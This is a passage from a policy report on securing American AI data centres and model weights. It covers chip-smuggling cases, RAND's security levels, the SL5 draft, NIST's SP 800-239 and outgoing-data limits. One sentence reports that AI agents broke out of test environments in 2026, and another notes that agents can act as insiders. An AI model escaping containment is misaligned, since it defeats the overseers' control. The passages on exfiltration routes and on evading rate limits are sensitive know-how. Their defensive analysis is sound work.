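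| Section 1513 | Companies that develop or host AI for the Pentagon | Yes, once procurement rules require it | For the Pentagon to decide | No |
| Foreign-investment review | Parties to certain foreign investments | Negotiated case by case | CFIUS | No, unless a foreign investor joins |
| Trade-secret law | Owners who want to sue a thief | "Reasonable measures" | A court, after the theft | Yes, as an incentive |
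| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No, they follow their own framework | Attorney General | To the developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with a link to the state | No, they follow their own framework | Attorney General and a new state office | To the developer from January 2027, if it has the link |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers with a link to the state | No, they follow their own framework | Attorney General, and auditors from 2028 | To the developer, with the main duties from 2028, if it has the link |
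| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market | "Adequate" protection | European Commission | To the developer, if it sells there |
| Executive Order 14409 and the accord | Companies that choose to take part | No | Under the accord, an auditor the company works with | Only if the developer joins |

The building's owner has hardly any duties under these rules, although it controls the doors, the guards and the power supply. Texas law adds little. The state's 2025 law on large electricity users, which applies to new sites of 75 megawatts or more, is meant to keep the grid stable. Its AI law bans certain harmful uses of AI but does not cover protecting weights, and its data-breach law protects personal information. The owner must still obey the export rules described earlier, so it cannot knowingly help to smuggle the chips. Otherwise, its main security obligations are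 probably those in its lease, which the state neither writes nor enforces.

California's SB 53, at least, requires the developer to describe and follow its own practices for securing model weights. Morrison Foerster observe that the law does not expressly limit its scope to developers based in California, though a company with no business there might challenge its application. If the developer also sells in Europe, European law requires "adequate" protection for both the model and the Texas site. But if it trains a model only for its own use in Texas, European law probably does not apply, nor do the New York and Illinois laws unless it uses the model in those states.

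The rules protect the chips less than the weights. Neither company has to keep an inventory for BIS, allow inspections or report the theft of a rack to it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required validated end users abroad to do all three. None of the rules in the table requires the developer to identify customers who rent its spare capacity.

Suppose an intruder copies a nearly finished model from the site in December 2026 and nobody is hurt. The site's owner may have to tell the developer, depending on the lease. The developer does not have to tell California, because nobody was killed or injured. If it is a private company, it also does not have to tell investors through the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the stolen model is already sold in Europe and the developer has signed the EU's code, the developer should report the theft to the European Commission within five days. No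 rule in the table would require the developer to tell the American government.

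## What risks does the gap leave open, and how large are they?

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, under the same thin rules as the Texas site. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. An earlier count of 500 large systems, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their performance and China 15 per cent.

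Both estimates are rough. The Federal Reserve (2026), which drew on Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because Chinese operators disclose little about their machines. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but these companies also run data centres abroad, so that figure does not show how much computing power is in the United States.

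Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly survey of AI, estimates that the world's AI chips have the combined computing power of 17.1 million H100s. If 72 per cent of that is in the United States, the country has the equivalent of roughly 12 million H100s. Much of it is in very large sites. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis had 200,000 chips, about three times as many as the Texas example. Those chips cost $7 billion.

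### Chips bought at home and shipped to China

The best evidence that smugglers buy chips inside the United States comes from Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation in Houston. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million wired from China helped pay for them. Click2Houston (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell company.

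The purchases looked ordinary. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS special agent, describes a Houston company, evidently Hao Global, that bought at least $60 million of GPUs from an American technology company. One consignment was ready for collection at the seller's distribution centre on 14 March 2025 and reached a warehouse in New York the next day. The warehouse firm took its orders from a logistics company in China, which typically gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents.

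The complaint alleges that workers at warehouses in New Jersey then replaced NVIDIA's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", apparently a company that does not exist. The export paperwork listed the chips as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". When agents interviewed the warehouse firm in May 2025, 14 pallets were waiting in New Jersey and 26 more were on the way.

Two other men charged in the investigation, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial in Houston, The Wire China reported in early March 2026. Prosecutors accuse Gong of directing the relabelling. Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Prosecutors say he recruited people to inspect the mislabelled chips and discussed a cover story to get detained goods released, but they do not accuse him of buying chips through the subsidiary.

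A domestic rule might well have stopped some of these shipments. According to the complaint, the buyers falsely told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries such as Taiwan and Thailand. If sellers had been required to confirm where an American buyer would install its chips, a shell company would have had to show them a data centre or convincingly fake one. A duty to account for the chips after delivery would have given BIS a second chance to notice they were gone.

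Such checks work less well when the seller is part of the scheme. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida alleged that four people had used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled a property deal, as a front to buy GPUs for China. One defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that the group exported 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, between October 2024 and January 2025. It says agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten H100 supercomputers and one of 50 H200s.

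An honest dealer should be suspicious when an estate agency orders hundreds of AI chips. But if the allegations are true, asking Raymond's company to vet its customers would not have helped. The manufacturer or the government would have needed its own record of who held the chips.

#### When the buyer admits that the chips are going abroad

In other cases, buyers allegedly told suppliers that the chips would leave the United States but lied about their destination. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He allegedly said that the equipment was for users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not need a licence at the time. The Los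 Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an order to an American manufacturer for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. The servers went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, and an alleged accomplice soon wrote that all 27 had gone on to China.

A rule on domestic buyers would have added little here, because the sellers already had a declared foreign destination to check. The licence requirement that began for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November 2026 addresses the problem more directly. It may also push smugglers towards Hsu's method, since a buyer who claims to be equipping a site in Texas still needs no licence.

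Checks on declared exports have sometimes worked. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged*, a Georgia man ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023 in the name of a company in Thailand. The California seller thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied into the emails. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. Prosecutors charged the Georgia man and two others in March 2026. The seller and the chipmaker had reason to ask questions because the servers were leaving the country.

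In the largest case, the buyer was a company in Southeast Asia. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that, according to prosecutors, three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, conspired to sell the buyer $2.5 billion of equipment, of which more than $510 million went to China. Super Micro is not a defendant. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three, Willy Sun, has admitted four charges. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man remains at large.

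The Super Micro case also suggests that inspectors can be deceived. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, prosecutors say inspectors saw dummy servers in place of machines that had already gone to China. A recording from December 2025 allegedly shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department inspection. The same method could fool an inspector in Texas who relied on stickers.

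#### How much of the smuggling is domestic?

The cases give a rough idea of scale. Lui's order works out at about $281,000 a server, or $35,000 a chip if each server held eight. At that price, the Hsu and Lui cases together involved about:

($160 million + $300 million) ÷ $35,000 ≈ 13,000 H100s

This probably overstates what reached China, because Hsu's total includes attempted exports. Epoch estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The two cases would account for about 2 per cent of that median. Only Hsu's case clearly involved buyers who falsely said the chips would stay in the United States.

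Most of the known smuggling seems to run through other countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It could detect the difference because both countries' customs services had recorded the trade. A sale from Dallas to Houston leaves no customs record, so the domestic share of smuggling could be larger than the prosecutions suggest.

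### What thieves have taken from developers

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets from an American company, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers, but no model weights. He copied the files to a personal account between 2022 and 2023, while working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

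Ding already had permission to read the files, so a stronger fence or firewall would not have stopped him. He pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop and saved it as PDFs before uploading it, which helped him avoid detection. A colleague also used Ding's badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China. A rule requiring close monitoring of insiders might have caught him earlier, but one that protected only weights would not have covered what he took.

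Weights have leaked too, though no known leak came from a foreign intelligence operation. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so better security at its own data centres would not have prevented the leak.

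No theft of a leading closed model had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, so claims that China is stealing such models' weights are unproven warnings, though they may be well founded. The evidence that Chinese state hackers can break into well-defended American networks is much firmer. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that these hackers have stayed inside critical networks unnoticed for months or even years.

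The public record also depends on what companies choose to disclose. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the intruder was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. The New York Times, which revealed the breach a year later, reported that the intruder had reached an internal discussion forum but not the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI may well have been right about the intruder, but an intelligence agency would have been better placed to check.

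### Chinese customers in American data centres

Little is public about how much American computing power Chinese companies rent. The Information, a technology news site, reported in June 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting advanced NVIDIA chips from Oracle inside the United States. The arrangement was apparently lawful, since the chips never left the country. A rule requiring Oracle to identify its customers would have changed little without a restriction on the rental itself, because Oracle already knew who ByteDance was.

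Identity checks would help more when the customer buys through an intermediary. In August 2024 Reuters found public tender documents showing that at least 11 Chinese institutions had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through a Chinese intermediary for an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s. Amazon has data centres in many countries, so the university may not have used chips in the United States. The payment would also have bought very little computing compared with what a leading model requires.

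The evidence that the Chinese military wants the chips themselves is better. FDD cites New York Times reporting on procurement documents in which the People's Liberation Army sought NVIDIA chips for units that work on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games. Those documents concern purchases, but a military buyer that cannot obtain chips has an obvious reason to try renting them through a front company.

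Most of the known large rentals took place outside the United States, and BIS wrote its November 2026 rule with them in mind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that BIS also put Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, on its trade blacklist that month, after allegations that it had helped supply China with restricted chips. These measures make renting harder in Southeast Asia but not in the United States. A Chinese developer that loses its servers in Malaysia might now look for an American provider, though it would risk losing access again if Washington changed the law.

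### Could a leading developer keep a state out?

IAPS concludes that AI data centres are "not on track to be secure against advanced nation-state threats". Its judgement draws on interviews with, and advice from, 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It pays particular attention to three kinds of attack that it thinks the industry has neglected:

- In a side-channel attack, a spy measures the electrical power or radio signals that a chip gives off and uses them to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Chip designs are proprietary, so independent researchers have trouble testing how well they resist this.
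- In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a cable, cooling unit or power system before the operator installs it. Data centres in the United States use some components made in China.
- An intruder who is already inside can move the weights out through a network meant for managing the machines, which the operator may watch less closely than the main one.

This evidence is limited because it rests on expert opinion rather than attempted break-ins. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the security consultancy Gladstone AI, reached a similar conclusion and warned that cheap acts of sabotage could disable a data centre for months, but it too relied largely on interviews. Developers know more about their own defences but disclose less about them. Anthropic has given one of the more specific accounts, and it did not design its May 2025 protections mainly to stop nation-states.

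Threats can also start inside the building, since in 2026 AI agents broke out of the test environments that were meant to contain them.

Pessimism about state attackers is still reasonable, because it fits the record of Chinese intrusions elsewhere and no developer has published evidence that it could withstand a determined intelligence service. But IAPS notes that foreign spies frequently breach high-security government systems too. A federal rule might therefore make theft slower, more expensive and easier to detect without making it impossible.

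### Don't the owners already have reason enough?

The best argument against a federal rule is that a company that has spent billions on chips, or hundreds of millions on training a model, already has a strong reason to protect them. This is partly right. Developers encrypt weights, employ security teams and limit access, and they know their own systems better than federal officials do.

The argument fails for diversion, though, because the owner may be the smuggler. Hao Global bought its chips in order to send them abroad. The seller does not necessarily lose out either, since it has already been paid. A cloud provider that rents chips to a Chinese company also makes money from the arrangement.

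The owner of model weights does lose something when they are stolen, but other people may lose more. IAPS expects companies to underinvest in security because they do not bear the full costs of a breach, which include harm to national security and to competitors. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $500 million in lost business and cost everyone else $5 billion. A security measure that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 5 per cent would then be worth:

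0.05 × $500 million = $25 million a year to the developer

0.05 × $5 billion = $250 million a year to everyone else

If the measure costs $100 million a year, the developer would lose money by paying for it, even though the benefit to the country is nearly three times the cost. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ones. If the public loss were only $500 million, the measure would be a waste of money. The argument for a rule therefore depends on stolen weights doing far more harm to the public than to their owner. That is plausible for a model that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, but less so for most others.

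#### Police, courts and chip sales

American law enforcement can also act more easily at sites inside the United States. Agents could enter the New Jersey warehouse without asking a foreign government, and they detained the chips there before the chips left the country. BIS cannot enter buildings in Malaysia so freely. Conditions that make sense for a building abroad may therefore be excessive for one the FBI can reach quickly.

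But the police have to know where to look. In New Jersey they acted on information about particular pallets, after other chips had already reached China. Punishment also can't undo the copying of model weights, and it may not deter everyone. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

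Sceptics can also point to American export policy. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, although the two figures use slightly different units. It would be odd to guard every American data centre while licensing sales on that scale. However, none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and NVIDIA later said it had halted deliveries of its H200. Licensing also lets the government choose the buyers and set conditions, which it cannot do with smuggling. Even so, the more chips the government allows to be sold to China, the less it gains by preventing the theft of a few thousand in the United States.

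#### Open models and missing cases

China does not need to steal open-weight models because it can download them. If open models were as capable as closed ones, protecting closed weights would do little for national security, though it would still matter to their owners. But while closed models are ahead, a theft could give China abilities that no open model yet has. Guarding a particular model becomes less valuable as open models catch up with it, so a rule would do better to concentrate on the newest models than to protect every closed model indefinitely.

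The lack of public cases of model theft is a harder objection to answer. Part of the reason is that owners may miss a theft or keep quiet about one, but that explanation could be used to defend almost any estimate of the danger. The evidence for chip smuggling is much stronger and includes guilty pleas, seized chips and trade records. The concern about model theft by foreign states rests on what they have done to other targets and on how much a leading model would be worth to them.

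## What security measures would a requirement have to ask for?

The protection a site needs depends on who is likely to attack it. Defences that stop a criminal gang may barely slow a foreign intelligence service, but protecting an ordinary chatbot against that service may waste money. RAND therefore sorted its 2024 recommendations for protecting model weights into five security levels, each for a stronger class of attacker than the last.

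### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Multifactor login, basic staff training, logs of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders | Restricted software for handling weights, approval by several people, attacks by hired experts |
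| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted computation, tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

The levels are cumulative, so a site at SL4 also has all the measures from SL1 to SL3. RAND also calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, in case some fail.

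A rule that required only SL2 would do little about dishonest employees such as Linwei Ding, the engineer who copied Google's chip secrets, because RAND did not include insider threats in that level. Some developers may recently have fallen short of even SL2. A speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops.

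RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An agency that turned them into law would have to define phrases such as "increased guarding".

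### Work on the highest level since 2024

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt since then to set out what SL5 requires. It is a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

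Thiergart and colleagues consider an attack operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge. They also aim to prevent sabotage and keep systems available, which RAND's 2024 study left out.

The draft's network has no connection to the internet, so it suits a model that a developer uses for its own research better than one it sells to the public. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for SL5 sites that run finished models. It divides the system into strictly separate parts joined by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. These are all designs or plans, so they do not show that a working site could keep such an attacker out.

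SL3 may be closer to becoming a usable standard. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop on AI data centres lists a talk by a RAND researcher on a "RAND SL3 Standard".

### A training site, layer by layer

The cost of making the Texas site, with its 67,000 H100s, meet the SL5 draft would be difficult to estimate, because reliable public figures for each measure are hard to find. RAND observes that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, but its experts disagreed widely about how much the SL4 and SL5 measures would reduce productivity.

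#### Perimeter and staff

Walls, guards and vetting protect against burglars, eavesdroppers and bribed technicians. Thiergart and colleagues borrow from ICD 705, the government's construction rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. These rooms normally have no windows, and their entrances have interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. Shielding keeps in the radio signals that side-channel attacks exploit. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is not locked away, as would presumably be the case in a running cluster. BIS's withdrawn rule for data centres abroad allowed 15 minutes.

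Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes:

2 × 168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours per person = 8.4 people

That means at least nine employees before allowing for holidays or illness, and a large site may have many such rooms. Repairs add to the burden, because hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026).

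Staff vetting may be the weak point. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can check its employees well enough without government help.

#### Hardware and firmware

An intruder who alters a server's firmware can remain in control after the operator reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disk. The usual defence is a root of trust, a protected component that checks the start-up software before the machine runs it. A chip can also use a key installed by its manufacturer to sign a statement of its identity and the firmware it is running, a process called attestation.

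Attestation could also help against chip smuggling. In the Super Micro case, the suspects allegedly swapped serial-number stickers to deceive an inspector. An inspector who had each chip sign a fresh message would not need to trust the stickers. However, the chips would have to be switched on, and a signature alone would not show which building they were in.

SL5 also requires protection against someone who opens the chip, where the weights must be unencrypted during calculations. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a chip could erase its secrets when it detects tampering. Commercial chips do not yet meet the draft's requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for some protections, and commercial manufacturers do not claim that their chips resist physical attacks.

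The main drawback here is delay, because manufacturers need years to develop new security features. The Texas operator cannot add missing circuits to H100s it already owns, so a one-year deadline might force it to replace the chips or seek an exemption.

#### The management network

Each server normally has a small extra processor, the baseboard management controller, which administrators use to restart the machine or install firmware remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system and has its own network. An intruder who takes over that network may be able to control thousands of servers without breaking into each one.

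The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating it as one of the most sensitive networks on the site. The operator should isolate it, restrict who can reach the controllers, monitor it where possible and vet the companies that supply the firmware. The main drawback is probably inconvenience, since administrators would be less free to fix machines remotely.

#### Traffic between accelerators

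Traffic inside a cluster is hard to inspect because it moves so fast. The H100's link speed is 900 gigabytes a second, so two terabytes of weights could pass between chips in a few seconds. The Foundation warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not work at such speeds.

Thiergart and colleagues therefore rely on encryption and strict control of software. Chips must encrypt everything they send to each other, which protects the data from someone who taps a cable. Systems that handle weights directly sit in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network that runs only software the developer has tested and signed. Researchers cannot write and run code there interactively, so even a small change has to go through testing first. They can experiment more freely in the rest of the network.

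Approving each program does not fully solve the problem, because an attacker might combine several approved operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

#### Checkpoint storage

A training run that saves a two-terabyte checkpoint every hour makes 24 copies of the model a day. The Foundation recommends protecting the storage system like other highly privileged systems, with strict access controls against theft and integrity checks against sabotage.

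The SL5 draft also requires two people to approve critical operations on weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest clearance. If this applied whenever the cluster reloaded a checkpoint after a fault, it would be expensive. A ten-minute wait for approval would leave the Texas chips idle for:

67,000 chips × 10 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 11,000 chip-hours

It would make more sense to require two people to take a checkpoint out of the enclave, but to let software reload checkpoints automatically inside it.

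#### Links to other sites

Some developers train one model across several data centres. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects such sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables and warn that attackers could intercept or alter the traffic between sites.

The SL5 draft requires each connection between sites to pass through two encryption devices made by different companies, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. It prohibits direct connections between weight enclaves in different buildings, so a developer moving a large model from Virginia to Texas would have to send it on an encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and list the question as unresolved.

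Incoming data also needs checking, because poisoned training data can sabotage a model. The draft requires the developer to hold outside data in a separate area until it passes screening, but no screening method yet works reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

#### Encrypted computation

Ordinary encryption protects weights while they are stored or being transferred, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside an area of the hardware that the operating system and the data centre's staff cannot read. It would be especially useful to the Texas developer, because it rents its chips from another company.

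RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the next strategic step, though it was not yet ready for everyday use. It does not protect weights from an employee the developer has authorised to copy them, and it is only as secure as the chip that enforces it.

### How fast could the weights leave?

RAND (from SL4 upwards) and the SL5 draft both call for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. A software limit would be weaker, because an intruder who took over the system might remove it. The method depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs people need from the model.

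Take a model with two terabytes of weights. A byte has eight bits, so that is 16 trillion bits:

16 trillion ÷ 100 million bits a second = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

16 trillion ÷ 1 million bits a second = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

A thief could copy the model weights over a weekend at 100 megabits a second, but would need about six months at one megabit a second, giving the security team that long to notice. BIS used the same six-month period in its withdrawn rule on foreign data centres.

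The lower limit also restricts legitimate use. One megabit is 125,000 bytes, or about 31,000 tokens if each token takes four bytes. If every user receives 50 tokens a second, the link can serve around 600 people at once. At 100 megabits it could serve about 60,000. A one-megabit limit might be enough for a training site, but it would be too low for a popular chatbot.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful. Judging by the arithmetic, the harm seems to depend greatly on what the site does. Thiergart and colleagues propose reducing legitimate traffic, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave.

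#### What a limit does not stop

A thief may not need all two terabytes. Developers often shrink models by storing each weight less precisely. If the thief cut each weight from 16 bits to four, the file would be a quarter of the size and would take 46 days to copy out at one megabit a second, though the model would probably lose some quality. The thief could also use several sites at once. If ten sites held the same model and each had its own one-megabit limit, a thief with access to all of them could copy a different tenth from each and have the full-size model in under 19 days.

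Even 185 days is not long for Chinese state hackers, who have stayed in some American networks for years. A limit gives defenders more time to detect a slow leak, but it helps little unless people or software are watching for one.

A network limit also does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the site or stealing another copy of the weights from a less protected server. It does not prevent distillation either, which needs only the model's ordinary answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the know-how behind a model can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A saboteur needs to get commands or bad data into the site, so a limit on outgoing data may not hinder him at all.

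### How well do existing standards fit?

Operators can already choose from many security standards. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation compared the needs of an AI training site with some of the most widely used standards, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, which auditors use to assess service companies. The Foundation looked for assumptions in each standard that would not hold at such a site, covering the site's layout, its points of control and what its operator can see.

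It concluded that the standards work well for the environments they were written for, and that many of their controls remain essential, but that their authors did not have AI training in mind. It found gaps in six areas:

- The standards focus on traffic into and out of a site, while most traffic in a training cluster stays inside.
- They do not fully account for how far an attack on the management network can spread.
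- Accelerators and their firmware add many components that an operator has to trust, and the small number of suppliers leaves it with little bargaining power.
- Checkpoints lack sufficient protection.
- Monitoring may be unable to keep up with the traffic, and operators may hesitate to stop an expensive cluster to investigate an attack.
- Outside classified settings, the standards rarely call for enough protection against signals that leak from equipment.

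The Foundation also found no common vocabulary for incidents such as the theft of weights or the poisoning of a training run. That could make a reporting rule hard to apply, because two companies might describe the same event differently.

To fix this, it proposes starting from the strictest set of controls in SP 800-53 and adding an "overlay", a document that explains how to adapt existing controls to a particular kind of system and what to add. NIST has taken the same approach to AI software since 2025, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), and Thiergart and colleagues also wrote their draft as an overlay on SP 800-53. Companies that already follow SP 800-53 would not have to start again, and inspectors would know most of the controls.

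The comparison shows what the standards leave out, but not how often those gaps let attackers in, because the Foundation compared documents and did not test sites.

### NIST's draft for AI data centres

NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, in July 2026, after the government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers and ask how AI data centres differ.

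They divide the computing environment into four zones. A customer's question arrives in the access zone, where a gateway checks who sent it and passes it on. Servers in the computing zone run the model and produce the answer. The storage zone holds weights, checkpoints and training data. Administrators run and monitor everything from the management zone.

The draft discusses 14 kinds of threat and technical challenge. Some are attacks on the model through its ordinary interface, such as distillation. Others arise when customers share hardware. For example, if an operator does not properly clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as possible insiders, because agents can act on their own inside the network. Even without an attacker, a faulty chip can spoil a training run by producing wrong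 results that nobody notices.

Their recommendations fall into six groups:

- Strengthen the gateway, and log questions and answers so that staff can spot distillation.
- Monitor who uses data and models, and keep records that auditors can check.
- Verify every request, even from inside the network, and use roots of trust and confidential computing.
- Require a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.
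- Design training so that it can recover from faults without starting again.
- Build security and continuous checks into the site from the beginning.

These measures are sensible, but most are too general to enforce as they stand. For instance, Guo and Tomlinson mention that high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through their gateways, but they do not suggest a limit. Unlike RAND, they also do not sort sites by the attackers each should withstand.

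#### What the draft leaves out

The draft covers only the computing environment. NIST plans to cover the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel in a related project. Guo and Tomlinson describe supply-chain attacks and dishonest insiders as threats but do not explain how to inspect a delivery or vet a technician.

A rule that simply adopted SP 800-239 would therefore leave out much of what the owner of the Texas building controls. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* observes that the draft describes security as shared by operators, customers and model owners, but gives operators more of the work. A binding rule would need to divide that work clearly, especially where one company owns the servers and another owns the weights.

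The public comment period for Guo and Tomlinson's draft closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST can revise the text before issuing a final version. Guo and Tomlinson present the draft as groundwork for later security guidelines, so even the final version would not necessarily be a standard that an inspector could apply.

### Outcomes, controls or tests?

A rule can name the result a company must achieve, the measures it must install or the tests it must pass.

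An outcome rule might require a developer to keep its weights safe from any attacker up to SL3. The developer could then choose the cheapest effective defences, and the government would not have to rewrite the rule for every new chip. But an inspector cannot directly check whether a site would withstand a crime syndicate. A site with no known thefts may be secure, but it may also have avoided theft by luck or failed to detect one. RAND also warns that organisations left to set their own requirements can reach very different conclusions about what good security involves. The EU's demand for "adequate" protection has this weakness, although its code of practice adds some detail.

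Fixed controls are easier to check, because an inspector can measure the speed of an outgoing link or read the log of who entered a room. RAND sees a risk that a company will pay attention to the list of controls instead of its own weaknesses. For example, a developer could comply with a limit on outgoing data from its training cluster but leave a spare copy of the weights on an ordinary office server. It would pass the inspection, but an attacker could still steal the weights from that server.

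Lists also go out of date, as the Foundation's comparison shows, and an inspection shows only what security was like on that day. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI systems change too often for occasional audits to be enough, and recommend automatic, continuous records.

Hired attackers, known as red teams, can find weaknesses that a checklist misses. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The team should also test what a dishonest employee could do. But a red team usually has far less time and money than a state, and it cannot lawfully blackmail an engineer. The company may also keep the team away from the systems it is most worried about.

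A clean result can easily mislead. Suppose a site has a serious flaw that a good team would find in one test out of four. The chance that three independent tests would all miss it is:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 42 per cent

The one-in-four figure is invented, but the calculation shows why passing a few tests does not prove that a site is secure.

Like RAND's levels, a rule could combine all three approaches. It could name the attacker a site must withstand, require a few controls that inspectors can measure, and use red teams to look for weaknesses those controls miss. This would be easiest up to SL3, where experts disagree mainly about details. Experts also disagree about which measures work at SL4 and SL5, so a long list of fixed controls there could commit companies to expensive measures that turn out to be mistaken.

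## What could the government require under laws it already has?

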